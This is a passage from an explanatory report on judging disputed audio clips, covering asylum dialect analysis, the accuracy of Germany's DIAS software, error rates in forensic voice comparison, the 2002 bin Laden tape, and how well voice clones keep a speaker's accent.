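Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy among people without training. Of the 80 non-linguists, 33 were on average more confident when they were wrong than when they were right. Only 4 of the 25 linguists were, so training may help people judge when their answers are right, even if it doesn't make them more accurate. Individual scores ranged from 17% to 83% among the non-linguists and from 28% to 78% among the linguists. An agency would therefore learn more from testing an analyst than from looking at the analyst's degree.

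Muhammad-Gombe and colleagues cite two smaller projects with similar results. In one, native speakers of Japanese classified a Japanese dialect about equally well with or without linguistic training, and both groups did better than linguists who had only studied the language. In the other, Scottish listeners were best at telling genuine Scottish accents from imitations, and linguists had no advantage. Like Wilson's experiment, both projects were master's theses at the University of York, so the evidence comes from a small circle of researchers. The Nigerian clips were also all in English, and speakers of four different languages may be easier to tell apart in English than people from neighbouring towns who share one language.

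### The Syrian reports

Matras studied the 50 Verified reports because he doubted how the company drew conclusions from individual features. In all 50 cases, Verified had found the speech inconsistent with the applicant's stated origin, the Home Office had refused asylum and the applicant had appealed. None of the 14 people who wrote the reports knew Arabic or Kurdish, and only one had specialised in phonetics.

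Some of the errors he describes come from assuming that a pronunciation is used in only one country. A young man from Raqqa sometimes used a glottal stop for qaf, and the report counted this as a sign of Cairo speech, although people in many Syrian cities do the same. In the Kurdish reports, Verified treated *xarin* for "food" as Iraqi and *xwarin* as Syrian, relying on a description of a dialect in Turkey that did not cover Syria. In one recording, the company's Syrian interviewer used both forms in the same sentence.

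In other reports, it was unclear how the evidence had been weighed. For a Kurdish applicant who said he came from Qamishli in north-eastern Syria, Verified listed 45 examples and marked 24 of them as consistent with his account, but concluded that his speech was "most likely inconsistent" with it. That could be defensible, since one revealing verb ending may be stronger evidence than ten uninformative vowels. But the report included no weights, so neither the applicant nor a judge could tell which examples the conclusion was based on.

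The most important disagreement concerns people who have moved. Five of the 25 Arabic speakers said they had left Syria at 14 or younger and lived in Egypt for several years. One of them, who had left Aleppo at 13, mixed Syrian and Egyptian forms, and Verified thought it more likely that he was Egyptian. A first tribunal agreed, but the Upper Tribunal overturned its decision because Verified had not considered his years in Egypt or explained the Syrian features in his speech.

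Jim Hoskin, Cambier-Langeveld and Foulkes answered Matras in 2020 in *Improving objectivity, balance and forensic fitness in LAAP*. Verified published their main objections in *Language analysis still under strain*. They argued that Matras in effect tests the evidence against a single hypothesis, the applicant's own story, which invites bias. They also said nobody can test how later influences affected a person's speech, because the effect is "inherently unknowable" and the applicant may have invented the history. The applicant bears the burden of proof, and in their view some experts who write for rejected applicants behave like witnesses for the defence.

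Their point about hypotheses is sound in principle. Speech that fits an applicant's story may fit another story equally well, and an analyst who never considers the other story won't notice. Matras replies that he doesn't start from one story but treats every region as possible until a combination of features rules it out. Verified's method compares two explanations, but how useful the comparison is depends on which two the company chooses.

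Suppose, using invented figures, that a mixture of Syrian and Egyptian forms turns up in the speech of 2 of 100 Syrians who never lived abroad, 30 of 100 Egyptians who pretend to be Syrian, and 60 of 100 Syrians who moved to Egypt as boys. The mixture is then 15 times as likely from an Egyptian pretending to be Syrian as from a Syrian who never lived abroad, but twice as likely again from a Syrian who moved as a boy. A report that compares only the first two explanations will count strongly against a Syrian who moved as a boy, even though his speech is what we would expect from his life history.

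The argument that later influences are unknowable also weakens the case against an applicant. If nobody can say how three years in Cairo would change the speech of a boy from Aleppo, his Egyptian forms can't count against him. Hoskin and his co-authors are right, though, that an applicant could make up a stay in Egypt to explain an Egyptian accent. An analyst can report that the speech fits the story, but officials then need other evidence of where he lived.

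Both sides had a stake in the outcome. Matras led a service that wrote reports for rejected applicants, Hoskin had written in defence of Verified's methods, and Cambier-Langeveld had defended the Dutch government's methods.

### In the British courts

Sprakab supplied the language reports before Verified won its contract. Between 2012 and 2014, applicants challenged Sprakab's reports in a series of appeals in England and Scotland that reached the UK Supreme Court, which ruled in May 2014. Matras calls the outcome ambivalent. The courts accepted that Sprakab had reasonable expertise and was qualified in principle to report on where a speaker came from. But they were troubled that it disclosed so little about its language consultants' qualifications, and they criticised it for playing an "advocacy role" on behalf of the Home Office. Judges could therefore keep using such reports, but had good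 reason to ask who had analysed the speech and whether that person had commented only on the language.

Later tribunals criticised Verified too. One judge called its data flawed and its assumptions about Kurdish unfounded. In 2020 the UK's Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration called for a minimum standard covering the authors' training in the language concerned, how they elicit speech, and access to the samples they use for comparison.

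### Thousands of cases but no error rate

The Home Office commissioned 4,760 reports from Sprakab and Verified between 2014 and 2017. These reports don't show how often analysts are wrong, because people who could prove their origin would not have needed an analysis, and hardly anyone learns where the applicants really came from.

Appeal outcomes are only a partial substitute for knowing where applicants came from. Matras knew the outcome of nine of his 50 cases, and the applicant had won eight of them. Judges often relied on a counter-report when they ruled for the applicant, so their decisions do not independently confirm its findings. The nine are also a subset of an unrepresentative sample. Matras examined only reports that had gone against applicants who then appealed with expert help, so his sample contains none of Verified's favourable findings and probably a higher share of mistakes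 than Verified's reports overall.

The selection of cases can also make an agency look more accurate. Officials choose which applicants to send for analysis and what question to ask about them. Cambier-Langeveld gave this preselection as one reason her colleagues could reach fairly firm conclusions in most cases. If many applicants claim to come from one country but speak the dialect of a very different one, an analyst can be right most of the time and still be poor at telling neighbouring dialects apart.

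Her study is the best-known attempt to get round the problem. In 2010 she examined eight Dutch cases in which the applicant's true origin had later become known, and by the following year she regarded the validity of the Dutch method as demonstrated. Eight cases are too few to support that. A method that failed 31% of the time would still get all eight right about once in 20 attempts, so even a perfect score could not rule out that failure rate with the usual 95% confidence. Cases in which the truth comes out may also be unusual. A passport that turns up years later can expose an impostor, while an honest man whose village kept no records may never be able to prove that he was telling the truth.

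### Germany's dialect software

Germany has partly automated the task. Since 2017 its asylum office, the BAMF, has used a program called DIAS, mainly for applicants without valid papers. The applicant describes a picture over the phone for two or three minutes. The program then compares the recording with statistical models of different dialects and produces a list of probabilities, such as 73% Levantine Arabic, 7% Kurdish and 5% Turkish.

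The German government published accuracy figures for its migration office's dialect recognition program in *Einsatz von Dialekterkennungssoftware im Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge*, an answer to questions from members of parliament in August 2022, but gave few details of how the office measured them. The program recognised about 80% of Arabic samples correctly from 2017 to 2020, and about 85% after the office retrained the models in 2021. The rate was 78% for Pashto and 73% for Dari and Persian. When asked for error rates, the government said it had none because the results were only an indication of origin, not proof.

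*KI-Einsatz beim BAMF* (Mrkaja, 2025) reports that in June 2024 Tobias Bocklet, who leads an academic evaluation of DIAS at the technical university in Nuremberg, put the system's success rate at 86% and that of human experts at just under 77%. The comparison is hard to judge without knowing who the experts were, how long they listened or how many answers they could choose from. Two years later the university had still not published its results, according to Juliane Beck's *Where Are You Really From?* (Verfassungsblog, 2026).

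Even a rate of 85% would be less impressive than it sounds, because the program sorts Arabic into only five broad groups: Levantine, Iraqi, Egyptian, Gulf and Maghrebi. A caseworker gave Mrkaja's source the example of Daraa, a Syrian city near the Jordanian border. Syrians were then receiving refugee status while Germany considered Jordan safe, but people on both sides of the border speak the same way. The program also can't make finer distinctions, such as between Suwayda and Damascus, because it would label speakers from both places "Levantine".

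The government also published how often the results supported applicants' accounts. In 2021, 22.5% did not, but this is not an error rate either, because it includes both false claims and the program's mistakes. If, for illustration, the program wrongly contradicted 15% of truthful applicants and rightly contradicted 85% of those who lied, about 89% of all applicants would have been truthful, and they would account for roughly 60% of the unsupportive results. A fairly accurate test can therefore cast doubt on many honest people.

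Some of the figures suggest a problem with the program itself. Its results supported the claims of 91% of Yemeni applicants in 2021 and 28% in the first half of 2022. The program has no model of Yemeni Arabic, and the government did not explain the drop, though a sudden rise in people pretending to be Yemeni could also have caused it. An asylum adviser whose clients are mostly Afghans told Mrkaja that Vietnamese had appeared in some analyses.

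Mark Liberman, a computational linguist, directs the consortium that supplied most of the training data. He told Mrkaja that people mix languages and dialects, that these have no sharp boundaries, and that he would want a well-documented evaluation before trusting the results. AlgorithmWatch's *The BAMF’s controversial dialect recognition software* reports that he had also doubted that a machine could learn to classify spoken Persian, Dari and Pashto, though he stressed that he was no expert on those languages.

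DIAS is still in use. In *Einsatz der Dialekterkennungssoftware DIAS im Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge* (2026), dated 20 November, the German government repeats that the results can neither confirm nor refute an applicant's origin and only help officials ask better questions. The BAMF stopped testing native speakers of Pashto in April 2023 to process the large number of Afghan cases faster. Beck found no court cases pending over the program in June 2026. She warns that officials may give its results more weight than the government intends, because dialect is often their only evidence besides the applicant's word.

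### From the asylum interview to the disputed clip

The clearest lesson for checking propaganda audio is to choose the listener carefully. The Nigerian listeners identified the accent of their own first language far better than the accents of other Nigerians. Nobody has measured this difference for Arabic, but an editor with a clip of a supposed Suwayda cleric should not expect a Damascene, let alone a Moroccan, to do as well as someone from Suwayda. She should also ask the listener to point to particular words and sounds, as Muhammad Shehada did with the name *al-Jihad*, and not accept a general feeling that the accent is foreign.

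Mixed dialects call for the same caution in a clip as in an interview. Several of Matras's applicants combined Syrian and Egyptian forms and overdid the Syrian ones, putting *mu* before verbs where both dialects have *ma*. An Egyptian actor playing a Syrian might make that mistake, but so might a nervous Syrian who has lived in Cairo and is trying to sound more like the people at home.

The difficulty of the task depends on whether the publisher names the speaker. If a clip is attributed to a particular cleric, the expert has a verification problem and can check the voice against the dialect he is known to speak. The al-Ahli call had two unnamed speakers, so it was closer to a classification problem. Experts could ask whether the men sounded Gazan, but if they did not, many other origins were possible, and the Nigerian listeners did worst when the right answer was not on their list.

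A verification team also has much less to work with than an asylum office. A LADO recording runs for 20 minutes or more, and the interviewer can ask another question if the applicant hasn't yet used a revealing word. A team checking a 25-second clip can't question the speaker. The Nigerian study provides the closest evidence of what listeners can do with so little speech, but its participants had the advantage of knowing the small set of likely answers in advance.

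The asylum office also knows whose voice it is analysing, because the applicant is on the line. In a disputed clip the speaker's identity is in doubt, as it was with the Yorkshire tape. Ellis was right that the man came from Sunderland, but the police wrongly assumed that he was the murderer, when he was a hoaxer called John Humble.

LADO also depends on human speakers acquiring their features together. *Miš* and the hard *g* together point to Egypt because people who grow up there learn both. Software that has learned from recordings of many speakers might combine features that no one person would acquire, or might reproduce one man's combination perfectly. None of the listeners in these experiments heard synthetic speech, so an editor cannot use their scores to estimate how often a dialect expert would accept a clone or reject a genuine voice because he suspected it was cloned.

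## How often do voice comparisons go wrong?

Dialect can place a speaker in a region, or at best a town. Practitioners of forensic speaker comparison try to tell individual speakers apart. Some use phonetic analysis, some use automatic software, and some combine the two.

### By ear and by measurement

In a phonetic analysis, the expert listens to both recordings and notes how each speaker pronounces particular sounds, whether his voice is creaky or breathy, and how he paces his sentences. She also takes measurements, most often of formants, the resonant frequencies of the throat and mouth. The two lowest formants mainly reflect which vowel someone is saying. Phoneticians expect the higher ones to reveal more about the individual, but recordings in criminal cases usually lack the fourth and fifth because phone lines cut off high frequencies.

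Similarity alone is weak evidence that two recordings are of the same man, because many people in his town may share the same features. The expert has to weigh how similar the recordings are against how common the shared features are among the other people who could have been speaking (the "relevant population" in forensic science). Suppose, with invented figures, that a cleric from Suwayda pronounces qaf as *q* in 90% of his conversations, and the speaker in a disputed clip also uses *q*. If 75% of men from Suwayda do the same, the likelihood ratio in favour of the cleric over another Suwayda man is 90/75, or 1.2. If only 5% of men from Damascus do, the ratio in favour of the cleric over a Damascus man is 90/5, or 18.

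A dialect expert can help to choose the right comparison. If she concludes that the speaker comes from Suwayda, the phonetician should compare the cleric with other Suwayda men. The *q* that the cleric shares with the speaker is then almost no evidence that the voice is his, because it is a feature of the whole province. Comparing him with Arabic speakers in general would mistake it for a trait of one man.

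Phoneticians seldom have counts like these, and their measurements vary greatly in how well they separate speakers. In *Reviewing the performance of formants for Forensic Voice Comparison*, Fairclough, Brown and Kirchhübel collected 277 results from 37 papers that tested formants on their own. The equal error rates ranged from below 10% to above 30%, and measuring more formants did not clearly improve them. Most of the papers used laboratory recordings, and only two used recordings from real cases. Practitioners also consider many other features, so these are not their error rates, but 97% of the experts in one survey measured formants, and courts in Northern Ireland require it.

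### From a score to a likelihood ratio

Automatic systems compare voices using a neural network rather than named features such as a *q*. Developers train the network on recordings of many people until it can tell them apart. It can then turn a recording of someone new into a list of numbers, called a speaker embedding. A second program compares the embeddings of two recordings and produces a score, which is usually higher when the voices are more alike.

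No fixed score means "same person", because scores also depend on how the recordings were made. According to research reviewed in *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), embeddings retain traces of the words, the microphone or phone line, and the length of the clip. Two clips of the same man tend to score lower when one comes from a phone and the other from a studio.

In an invented example, a system gives a pair of recordings a score of 0.5. Among pairs of studio recordings, 2 in 100 same-speaker pairs and 4 in 100 different-speaker pairs score about 0.5, so the likelihood ratio is 2/4, which is weak evidence for two speakers. Among pairs that combine a phone call with a sermon, the figures are 20 and 1 in 100, so the ratio is 20, which is fairly strong evidence for one speaker.

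Operators therefore calibrate the system by running it on many pairs of recordings of known speakers, made under conditions like those of the case. They then fit a curve that converts scores into likelihood ratios. For the Suwayda cleric, they would need phone calls and sermons from dozens of other men who speak his dialect, and a newsroom is unlikely to have those recordings.

Published error rates can be very low when the test recordings resemble those the system was designed for. Yang and colleagues cite equal error rates of 0.87% and 0.39% for two systems on a standard benchmark, but warn against using such figures as error rates for a particular case. They also note that performance drops when one recording contains shouting or whispering, as a secretly recorded quarrel easily could.

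### Listeners against a machine

In *Speaker identification in courtroom contexts*, Basu, Bali and colleagues (2022) tested such a system under much harder conditions to find out whether a judge would do better to rely on the software or listen to the recordings himself.

Each of the 61 pairs of clips reflected the recording conditions in a real criminal case. One clip was a landline call with a babble of voices in the background, and the other was an interview in an echoing room with a noisy ventilation system. All the speakers were Australian men, and each clip lasted about 15 seconds. In 31 of the pairs, both clips came from the same man. The 169 listeners all had university degrees but no training. For each pair, they judged whether the voices were more likely to sound as they did if one man was speaking or if two were, and typed how many times more likely.

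The researchers scored these answers with a measure called the log-likelihood-ratio cost, or Cllr:

Cllr = ½ × [average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) for same-speaker pairs + average of log₂(1 + LR) for different-speaker pairs]

LR is the listener's likelihood ratio in favour of a single speaker. An LR of 1 favours neither explanation and receives a penalty of 1. If both clips come from the same man, an LR of 100 receives a penalty of 0.01, but an LR of 1/100 receives 6.7. Lower overall scores are better, and a listener who always answers 1 scores exactly 1.

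One listener almost always typed 100 and had a Cllr of 2.29, while another always typed 2 and had a Cllr of 0.93. These figures imply that both were probably right about two-thirds of the time, and the appropriate answer at that accuracy is 2. The first listener was no worse at telling voices apart, but a court that accepted her answers of 100 would be badly misled.

The automatic system had a Cllr (the main measure of error, where lower is better) of 0.42, and the best listener had 0.51. Most listeners had a Cllr of 1 or higher, so they would have done at least as well by giving every pair a likelihood ratio of 1, which means the evidence favors neither the same speaker nor different speakers. The system also put 87% of the pairs in the right category, more than any listener did.

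| Listeners | Number | Cllr of 1 or worse |
|---|---|---|
| Australian | 53 | 30 (57%) |
| North American | 61 | 33 (54%) |
| Spanish-speaking | 55 | 41 (75%) |

Familiarity with the language helped, but the benefit of knowing the accent was less clear. Nine Australians did better than the best North American, and the typical Australian did somewhat better than the typical North American. But about the same share of both groups did no better than if they had always answered 1. Basu and colleagues summarise an experiment with southern British English in which Vincent Hughes and colleagues found no link between listeners' error rates and how well they said they knew the accent. A Suwayda listener's advantage in recognising a Suwayda accent may therefore be of limited use in telling two Suwayda men apart.

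Most listeners were also more inclined than the system to answer "different speakers". The phone line and the echoing room probably made recordings of the same man sound like different people. Someone who compares a crackling clip with clear recordings of a cleric's sermons could make the same mistake.

In a second experiment, 57 other North Americans could see the system's likelihood ratio for each pair. They did much better than the North Americans who had only listened, but none had a lower Cllr than the system alone, and only one classified more pairs correctly. Basu and colleagues conclude that judges should rely entirely on a validated system and not try to identify the speaker themselves.

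Their evidence supports that advice for recordings like these, but they tested only 61 pairs, so the system's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 76% to 93%. The researchers had also calibrated the system on recordings of the same type, while the listeners had no practice or feedback. Several of the researchers belong to the laboratory that developed the system. The listeners were comparing strangers' voices, so their results are weak evidence of how well a trained phonetician or a cleric's brother would do.

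Voice comparison is also less accurate with shorter recordings. With clips of 46 and 126 seconds, the same system had a Cllr of 0.21, half its Cllr for 15-second clips. Basu and colleagues also describe an older system whose equal error rate rose from 7% with 20 seconds of speech to 23% with five seconds.

### No general error rate for practitioners

Trained practitioners have taken part in far fewer tests. In 2010 and 2012 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran tests of "human-assisted speaker recognition", in which people could listen to the recordings as well as use software. Most participants in 2010 judged only 15 pairs of recordings, so one mistake raised their error rate by almost seven percentage points. The sound quality was good, but the organisers had deliberately chosen pairs that confused both earlier software and pilot listeners.

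In one study with these recordings, untrained listeners had error rates from 34% to 56%, when guessing would give about 50%. Practitioners using phonetic methods did better. According to Basu and colleagues, they matched an automatic system's error rate in one comparison and had a lower one in another. Developers have since replaced those systems with much better ones, so the results don't show how a phonetician would compare with current software.

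An expert can also lower her error rate by declining difficult cases. Yang and colleagues describe two studies of "voiceprint" examiners, who compared spectrograms, which show how the energy in speech is spread across time and frequency. In one, Michigan State University trained 29 examiners and collected 34,996 of their comparisons. In conditions designed to resemble casework, the examiners wrongly identified a speaker in about 6% of cases and wrongly ruled out the true speaker in about 13%. The researchers estimated that these rates would have fallen to 2% and 5% if the examiners had been allowed to withhold an opinion when unsure, but they would then have decided only 74% of the comparisons.

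A later survey of 2,000 comparisons by FBI examiners reported error rates of 0.31% and 0.53%, but the examiners reached a decision in only 34.8% of the comparisons. A team asked about one viral clip can't choose an easier one, but it can say the clip is too poor to judge.

Speech scientists have since rejected matching spectrograms by eye, but some police laboratories still use spectrograms to identify speakers. Yang and colleagues cite an INTERPOL survey with 91 responses from 69 countries, in which respondents used spectrograms, listening, acoustic measurement, automatic systems or a combination. In a separate survey of 39 practitioners, about two-fifths used automatic systems, always together with human analysis.

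There is no general error rate for such a varied profession, and an editor could infer little about any one expert from an average. The editor would learn more by asking how well the expert's own method performed on recordings of similar length, quality and dialect, how many pairs she tested, and how often she declined to answer.

### The bin Laden tape

Disagreements over method became public after 12 November 2002, when Al Jazeera broadcast an audio recording attributed to Osama bin Laden, the leader of al-Qaeda. The speaker praised recent attacks, so if the tape was genuine, bin Laden had survived the American bombing of Afghanistan the previous year.

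Technical experts, linguists and translators at the CIA and the National Security Agency compared the voice on the tape with earlier recordings, according to CBS News. They concluded that the tape was authentic, unedited and recent, but officials said they could not be 100% certain (Los Angeles Times' *Officials Say Voice Is Bin Laden’s*). Bergen (2002), in *New bin Laden audiotape*, was "98 percent sure" that the voice was bin Laden's. He was one of the few Western journalists who had met bin Laden, and he also recognised the rhetoric, including the word "pharaoh". But others in bin Laden's circle used that word, so an impostor could have known it.

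American television networks consulted Tom Owen, a voice analyst in New Jersey. Popular Science's *Graphing the Voice of Terror* describes how he compared the tape with a 1998 interview, one of the few recordings he was certain were of bin Laden. The two had only about half a dozen words in common, but the board that certified Owen required at least 20 for a positive identification. Noise also hid most of the formants. Owen listened to alternating 2.5-second segments of the two recordings and decided that the speaker was the "same guy". He would not describe the vocal quirks he had heard because he did not want to help impostors, so other experts could not check them.

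The Swiss research institute IDIAP reached the opposite conclusion with an automatic system. Its director, Hervé Bourlard, told French television that he was 95% certain the speaker was not bin Laden, according to Swissinfo's *Bin Laden tape “faked”*. The Irish Times' *Bin Laden tape fake* reports that the system had recognised bin Laden in 19 of 20 known recordings, which Bourlard took to mean only a 5% risk of error in calling the new tape a fake.

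That reasoning confuses two probabilities. One rejection in 20 is an estimate of how often the system rejects the real bin Laden. The chance that a rejected tape is an impostor's also depends on how often the system rejects other men and how likely an impostor was before the test. Even the 5% was very uncertain, since a system that wrongly rejected bin Laden a quarter of the time could still make only one mistake in 20 tests. Bourlard soon sounded much less confident, though he still leaned towards an impostor. Bulman (2002), *Swiss tests cast doubt on whether terror tape was from Bin Laden*, quotes him as saying, "One mistake in 20 is not very reliable."

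Popular Science gives a fuller account of the test, with different numbers. IDIAP built its model of bin Laden's voice from 15 recordings, then tested it on 15 other recordings of him and 16 of other Arabic speakers. The model wrongly rejected bin Laden once and correctly rejected all 16 recordings of other speakers, including two imitations of him. But the disputed tape fell only just on the "not bin Laden" side of the boundary, and IDIAP put the probability of an impostor at 55% to 60%.

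If IDIAP started from even odds, that result amounts to a likelihood ratio of only 1.2 to 1.5 in favour of an impostor. Someone who had been 90% sure that the speaker was bin Laden should still have been at least 85% sure afterwards. The Swiss evidence was too weak to overturn even a moderately confident judgement, although the American and Swiss conclusions sounded contradictory.

The recording conditions may explain the result. IDIAP's reference material came from videotapes, while the disputed recording was of telephone quality. Bourlard said that many of the known recordings were poor too, but a bad videotape and a bad phone line distort a voice differently. The following year, *Person Authentication by Voice* (Bonastre, Bimbot and colleagues, 2003) stated that operators must set a system's threshold using recordings made in similar conditions. The paper did not name the tape, but it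 said that "recent events" had made a warning necessary. It concluded that no method could identify a person by voice with absolute certainty.

The Jožef Stefan Institute's *Osama bin Laden*, a Slovenian analysis, also found important differences when it compared the tape with older recordings by machine. But it criticised the Swiss researchers for ruling out the possibility that illness had changed bin Laden's voice. According to The Irish Times, Bernard Gautheron, who ran a phonetics laboratory in Paris, thought there was a "very strong probability" that the tape was genuine.

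When Al Jazeera broadcast another tape a few months later, IDIAP declined to analyse it. The journalist Hughes reported in *Swiss won't verify “bin Laden” tape* that the institute also thought the November recording was unlikely ever to be properly authenticated, because its quality was poor and there were few voice samples. Bin Laden appeared in a new video in October 2004, so he had been alive to make the tape, but that doesn't prove the voice was his. The technical dispute seems never to have been settled in public.

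### When a clone matches the voice

The analysts had little reason to suspect a clone in 2002. Markowitz, in *Bin Laden Speaking*, quotes a specialist who had never heard synthetic speech that could reproduce "the hectoring and invective in his speeches". Bonastre and colleagues, however, include a ban on speech synthesis in their list of conditions that make automatic speaker recognition more reliable.

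Anyone who publishes a clone breaks that condition. Basu and colleagues calibrated their system with pairs of recordings, some of one man and some of two different men. Its likelihood ratios in favour of a single speaker reached about 750, meaning that the measured similarity was about 750 times more likely if both recordings were of the same man than if they were of two different Australian men. The ratio doesn't measure how often a clone of the speaker's voice would match as closely. A forger could also generate the same sentence 50 times, run each version through comparison software and publish the one with the highest score.

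Yang and colleagues argue against the word "voiceprint", with cloning as the last step in their argument. They accept that voices contain information about who is speaking, but they call it a fallacy to believe that everyone has a unique and stable vocal imprint, like a fingerprint. The same person sounds different when he is tired, ill, angry or 20 years older, and different people's voices overlap. Queen Elizabeth II's vowels, for example, changed noticeably between her Christmas broadcasts of the 1950s and those of the late 1960s.

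Cloning would still be a problem even if every voice were unique, because a good enough copy would match the original. A close match can nevertheless make it more likely that the apparent speaker spoke the words, because it is good evidence that the voice is not a stranger's. Yang and colleagues conclude that a close match is not, by itself, evidence that he spoke them, which goes too far if taken literally.

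Suppose an editor initially thinks that a clip is equally likely to be genuine, a recording of a stranger from the cleric's province, or a clone. With the invented match rates used earlier (80% for the cleric, 1% for a stranger and 60% for a clone), a very close match would change her estimates as follows:

| Explanation | Before the match | After the match |
|---|---|---|
| The cleric | 33% | 57% |
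| A stranger | 33% | 1% |
| A clone of the cleric | 33% | 43% |

The match almost eliminates the stranger, but it makes both the cleric and the clone more likely.

Forensic practitioners can reply that speaker comparison is one part of an examination and that other tests check for editing and synthesis. Yang and colleagues, who include specialists in forensic voice comparison, make much the same distinction: they want reports to separate speaker comparison from authentication, and to consider cloning as a third explanation wherever it is plausible. This is a reasonable defence of the method, but it helps an editor only if somebody carries out the other tests.

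A clear mismatch can be more useful than a match. If good recordings show that the voice in a clip differs from the named man's in ways that the phone line, his health and his mood can't explain, he probably did not speak the words. This is true whether the clip used a stranger, an actor or a clone that lost some of his accent. In the Jaramana case, Marwan Kiwan's video denial gave investigators at least one recording of his real voice, and a careful comparison with the clip might have cleared him.

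## Do voice clones reproduce a speaker's dialect?

Some clones lose part of their target's accent, while others keep nearly all of it. This depends largely on where the pronunciation comes from, which differs between text-to-speech cloning and voice conversion.

### When software reads a script

King (2026), in *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection*, describes a typical commercial text-to-speech system as a chain of three steps. The first converts written text into spoken words, so "£1.99" becomes "one pound ninety nine". The second predicts how those words should sound, and the third generates the sound. Some recent systems skip most of the first step and learn pronunciation directly from tens of thousands of hours of transcribed podcasts, audiobooks and online videos. To clone a voice, the user adds a short sample of the target's speech. In the method most common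 in research, the sample influences the output without retraining the system.

The training recordings largely determine which dialects the software can speak. *PilotTTS* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system first trained on Chinese and English. At that stage, the system spoke Mandarin even when the voice sample contained features of another Chinese dialect.

Written text often doesn't show which sound to use. Arabic spelling uses the same letter qaf whether the reader says *q* or a glottal stop, and the same letters for *madrase* and *madrasa*. It also usually omits short vowels. Even if a forger writes a script in perfect Suwayda dialect, the software may not pronounce it as a man from Suwayda would.

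The voice sample can help with that guess. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this with *Habibi*, an open-source system for Arabic dialects. They generated speech using a voice sample and its transcript, then again with the sample blanked out, and had a speech recognition program transcribe the results. Without the sample, the share of Emirati Arabic words the program got wrong rose from 4.9% to 10.7%. The developers conclude that their system uses the sample to find the right pronunciation for a dialect. But errors in standard Arabic rose by almost the same amount, so part of the benefit has nothing to do with dialect.

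A sample also contains only what the target said when it was recorded. Neither the software nor an expert can learn much from a cleric's sermons about how he pronounces qaf in everyday speech.

These gaps can lead to uneven speech. King lists several typical faults of text-to-speech systems, including a regional accent that changes within a sentence. Sun and colleagues say such systems may pronounce common words consistently but slip into a different accent on rare ones. In a propaganda clip, the rare words might be the names of villages, families or armed groups.

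### When a person supplies the speech

In voice conversion, somebody first says the words. The software separates his words and the rise and fall of his pitch from the sound of his voice, then generates the same speech in the target's voice. King points out that there is no clear rule for what the software should change and what it should keep, because pitch and timing convey both the speaker's identity and his meaning. Sun and colleagues report that voice conversion changes the general quality of the voice but doesn't reliably reproduce the target's accent.

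This limitation helps a forger who has the right source speaker. A man from Suwayda who records the script supplies the *q*, the grammar and the rhythm that text-to-speech software might get wrong. If a Damascene records it instead, many of his glottal stops will probably remain in the clone.

| Part of the dialect | In text-to-speech cloning, it comes from | In voice conversion, it comes from |
|---|---|---|
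| Vocabulary and grammar | whoever wrote the script | the person speaking, or his script |
| Sounds | the training recordings, the spelling and the voice sample | mostly the person speaking |
| Sentence melody | the training recordings and the voice sample | mostly the person speaking, at the target's usual pitch |

The speaker does not have to know about the forgery. Starting in late August 2023, an anonymous TikTok account posted what it called leaked recordings of Omar al-Bashir, Sudan's former president, who had not appeared in public for a year. Ibrahim Haithar, a Sudan expert at BBC Monitoring, said in the BBC's *AI: Voice cloning tech emerges in Sudan civil war* (2023) that the voice sounded like Bashir's. He was suspicious only because he doubted that such a sick man could speak so clearly.

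A social media user then recognised the first recording. A Sudanese political commentator known as Al Insirafi had said the same words in a live broadcast two days before the clip appeared. The two men do not sound much alike, but the recordings play in perfect sync. The BBC found at least four more clips that matched his broadcasts. It concluded that someone had probably used voice conversion, and found no evidence that Al Insirafi was involved.

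Anyone who checked those clips for Sudanese Arabic was therefore hearing the words and timing of a real Sudanese speaker. A dialect expert might still have noticed a difference between his speech and Bashir's, but only with good recordings of Bashir in conversation and a clearer clip than the account's "leaks", which were as grainy as a bad phone call.

### Clones of accented speakers

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) made the most direct comparison of accented and standard speech in *Acoustic and Perceptual Differences Between Standard and Accented Speech*. They used recordings of 20 standard Mandarin speakers from one collection and 20 speakers with heavy regional accents from another. Three commercial services, ElevenLabs, MiniMax and AnyVoice, cloned each voice from about 20 seconds of speech. Each clone then read the transcripts of three other recordings of the same speaker, so the researchers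 could compare each original sentence with a cloned version.

They made the comparison first by computer, using five of the neural networks that turn a voice into a speaker embedding. All five placed the clones of accented speakers further from their originals than the clones of standard speakers, and for three of the five the difference was statistically significant. But real recordings of one person also differ from each other, so the researchers subtracted that variation:

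clone divergence = average distance from original to clone − average distance between originals

With one widely used network, ECAPA-TDNN, the average distance from original to clone was 0.416 for standard speakers and 0.491 for accented ones. After the subtraction, the figures were 0.079 and 0.074. Accent had no reliable effect on this measure with any of the five networks.

Listeners rated on a five-point scale how much each clone sounded like the original speaker, and gave lower ratings to clones of accented speakers. The odds of a higher rating were about 3.7 times as great for standard speakers as for accented speakers with AnyVoice, and about 3.4 times as great with MiniMax. Ratings of ElevenLabs clones did not differ reliably between the two groups, but for both groups listeners found these clones much less like the originals than the other tools' clones.

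Yang and colleagues also found the clones easier to understand than the real recordings, and the improvement was larger for accented speakers. They suggest that the software weakened the accents, which made the speech clearer but less like the original speaker's.

That explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it directly, because nobody rated the accents. The two sets of recordings also differed in more than accent. The standard speech came from a collection made for building text-to-speech systems, while the accented speech came from a conversational one. People mumble and hesitate in conversation, so a clone reading the transcript would be easier to follow even if its accent were perfect. The conversational style may also explain why the accented speakers' real recordings varied more.

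The choice of listeners also limits the study. Of the 138 participants, the researchers kept 67, all native Mandarin speakers. They excluded anyone from the same broad dialect region as the accented speakers, and people who listened without headphones, left the test unfinished or took it twice. Excluding people from that region made sense for a study of how easily outsiders understand the accent, but the results therefore include no judgements from dialect insiders. An outsider can notice that an accent has become weaker without knowing whether what remains is right for the speaker's home town.

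The computer results matter to verification teams because speaker comparison software uses similar embeddings. A high score from that software is therefore weak evidence that the accent in a clip matches the named man's.

### Clones judged by people who share the accent

In *It's not a representation of me*, Michel, Kaur and colleagues (2025) tested two commercial services, Speechify and ElevenLabs. Their listeners, by contrast, spoke English with the same broad accent as the voices they heard.

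In the first experiment, 250 people listened to the services' ready-made voices and chose the accent from a list of five.

| Accent according to the service | Listeners who agreed, Speechify | Listeners who agreed, ElevenLabs |
|---|---|---|
| American | 98% | 100% |
| British | 90% | 82% |
| Australian | 81% | 0% |
| African | 78% | 10% |
| Indian | 67% | 12% |

When listeners disagreed with the label, they mostly thought the voice was British or American.

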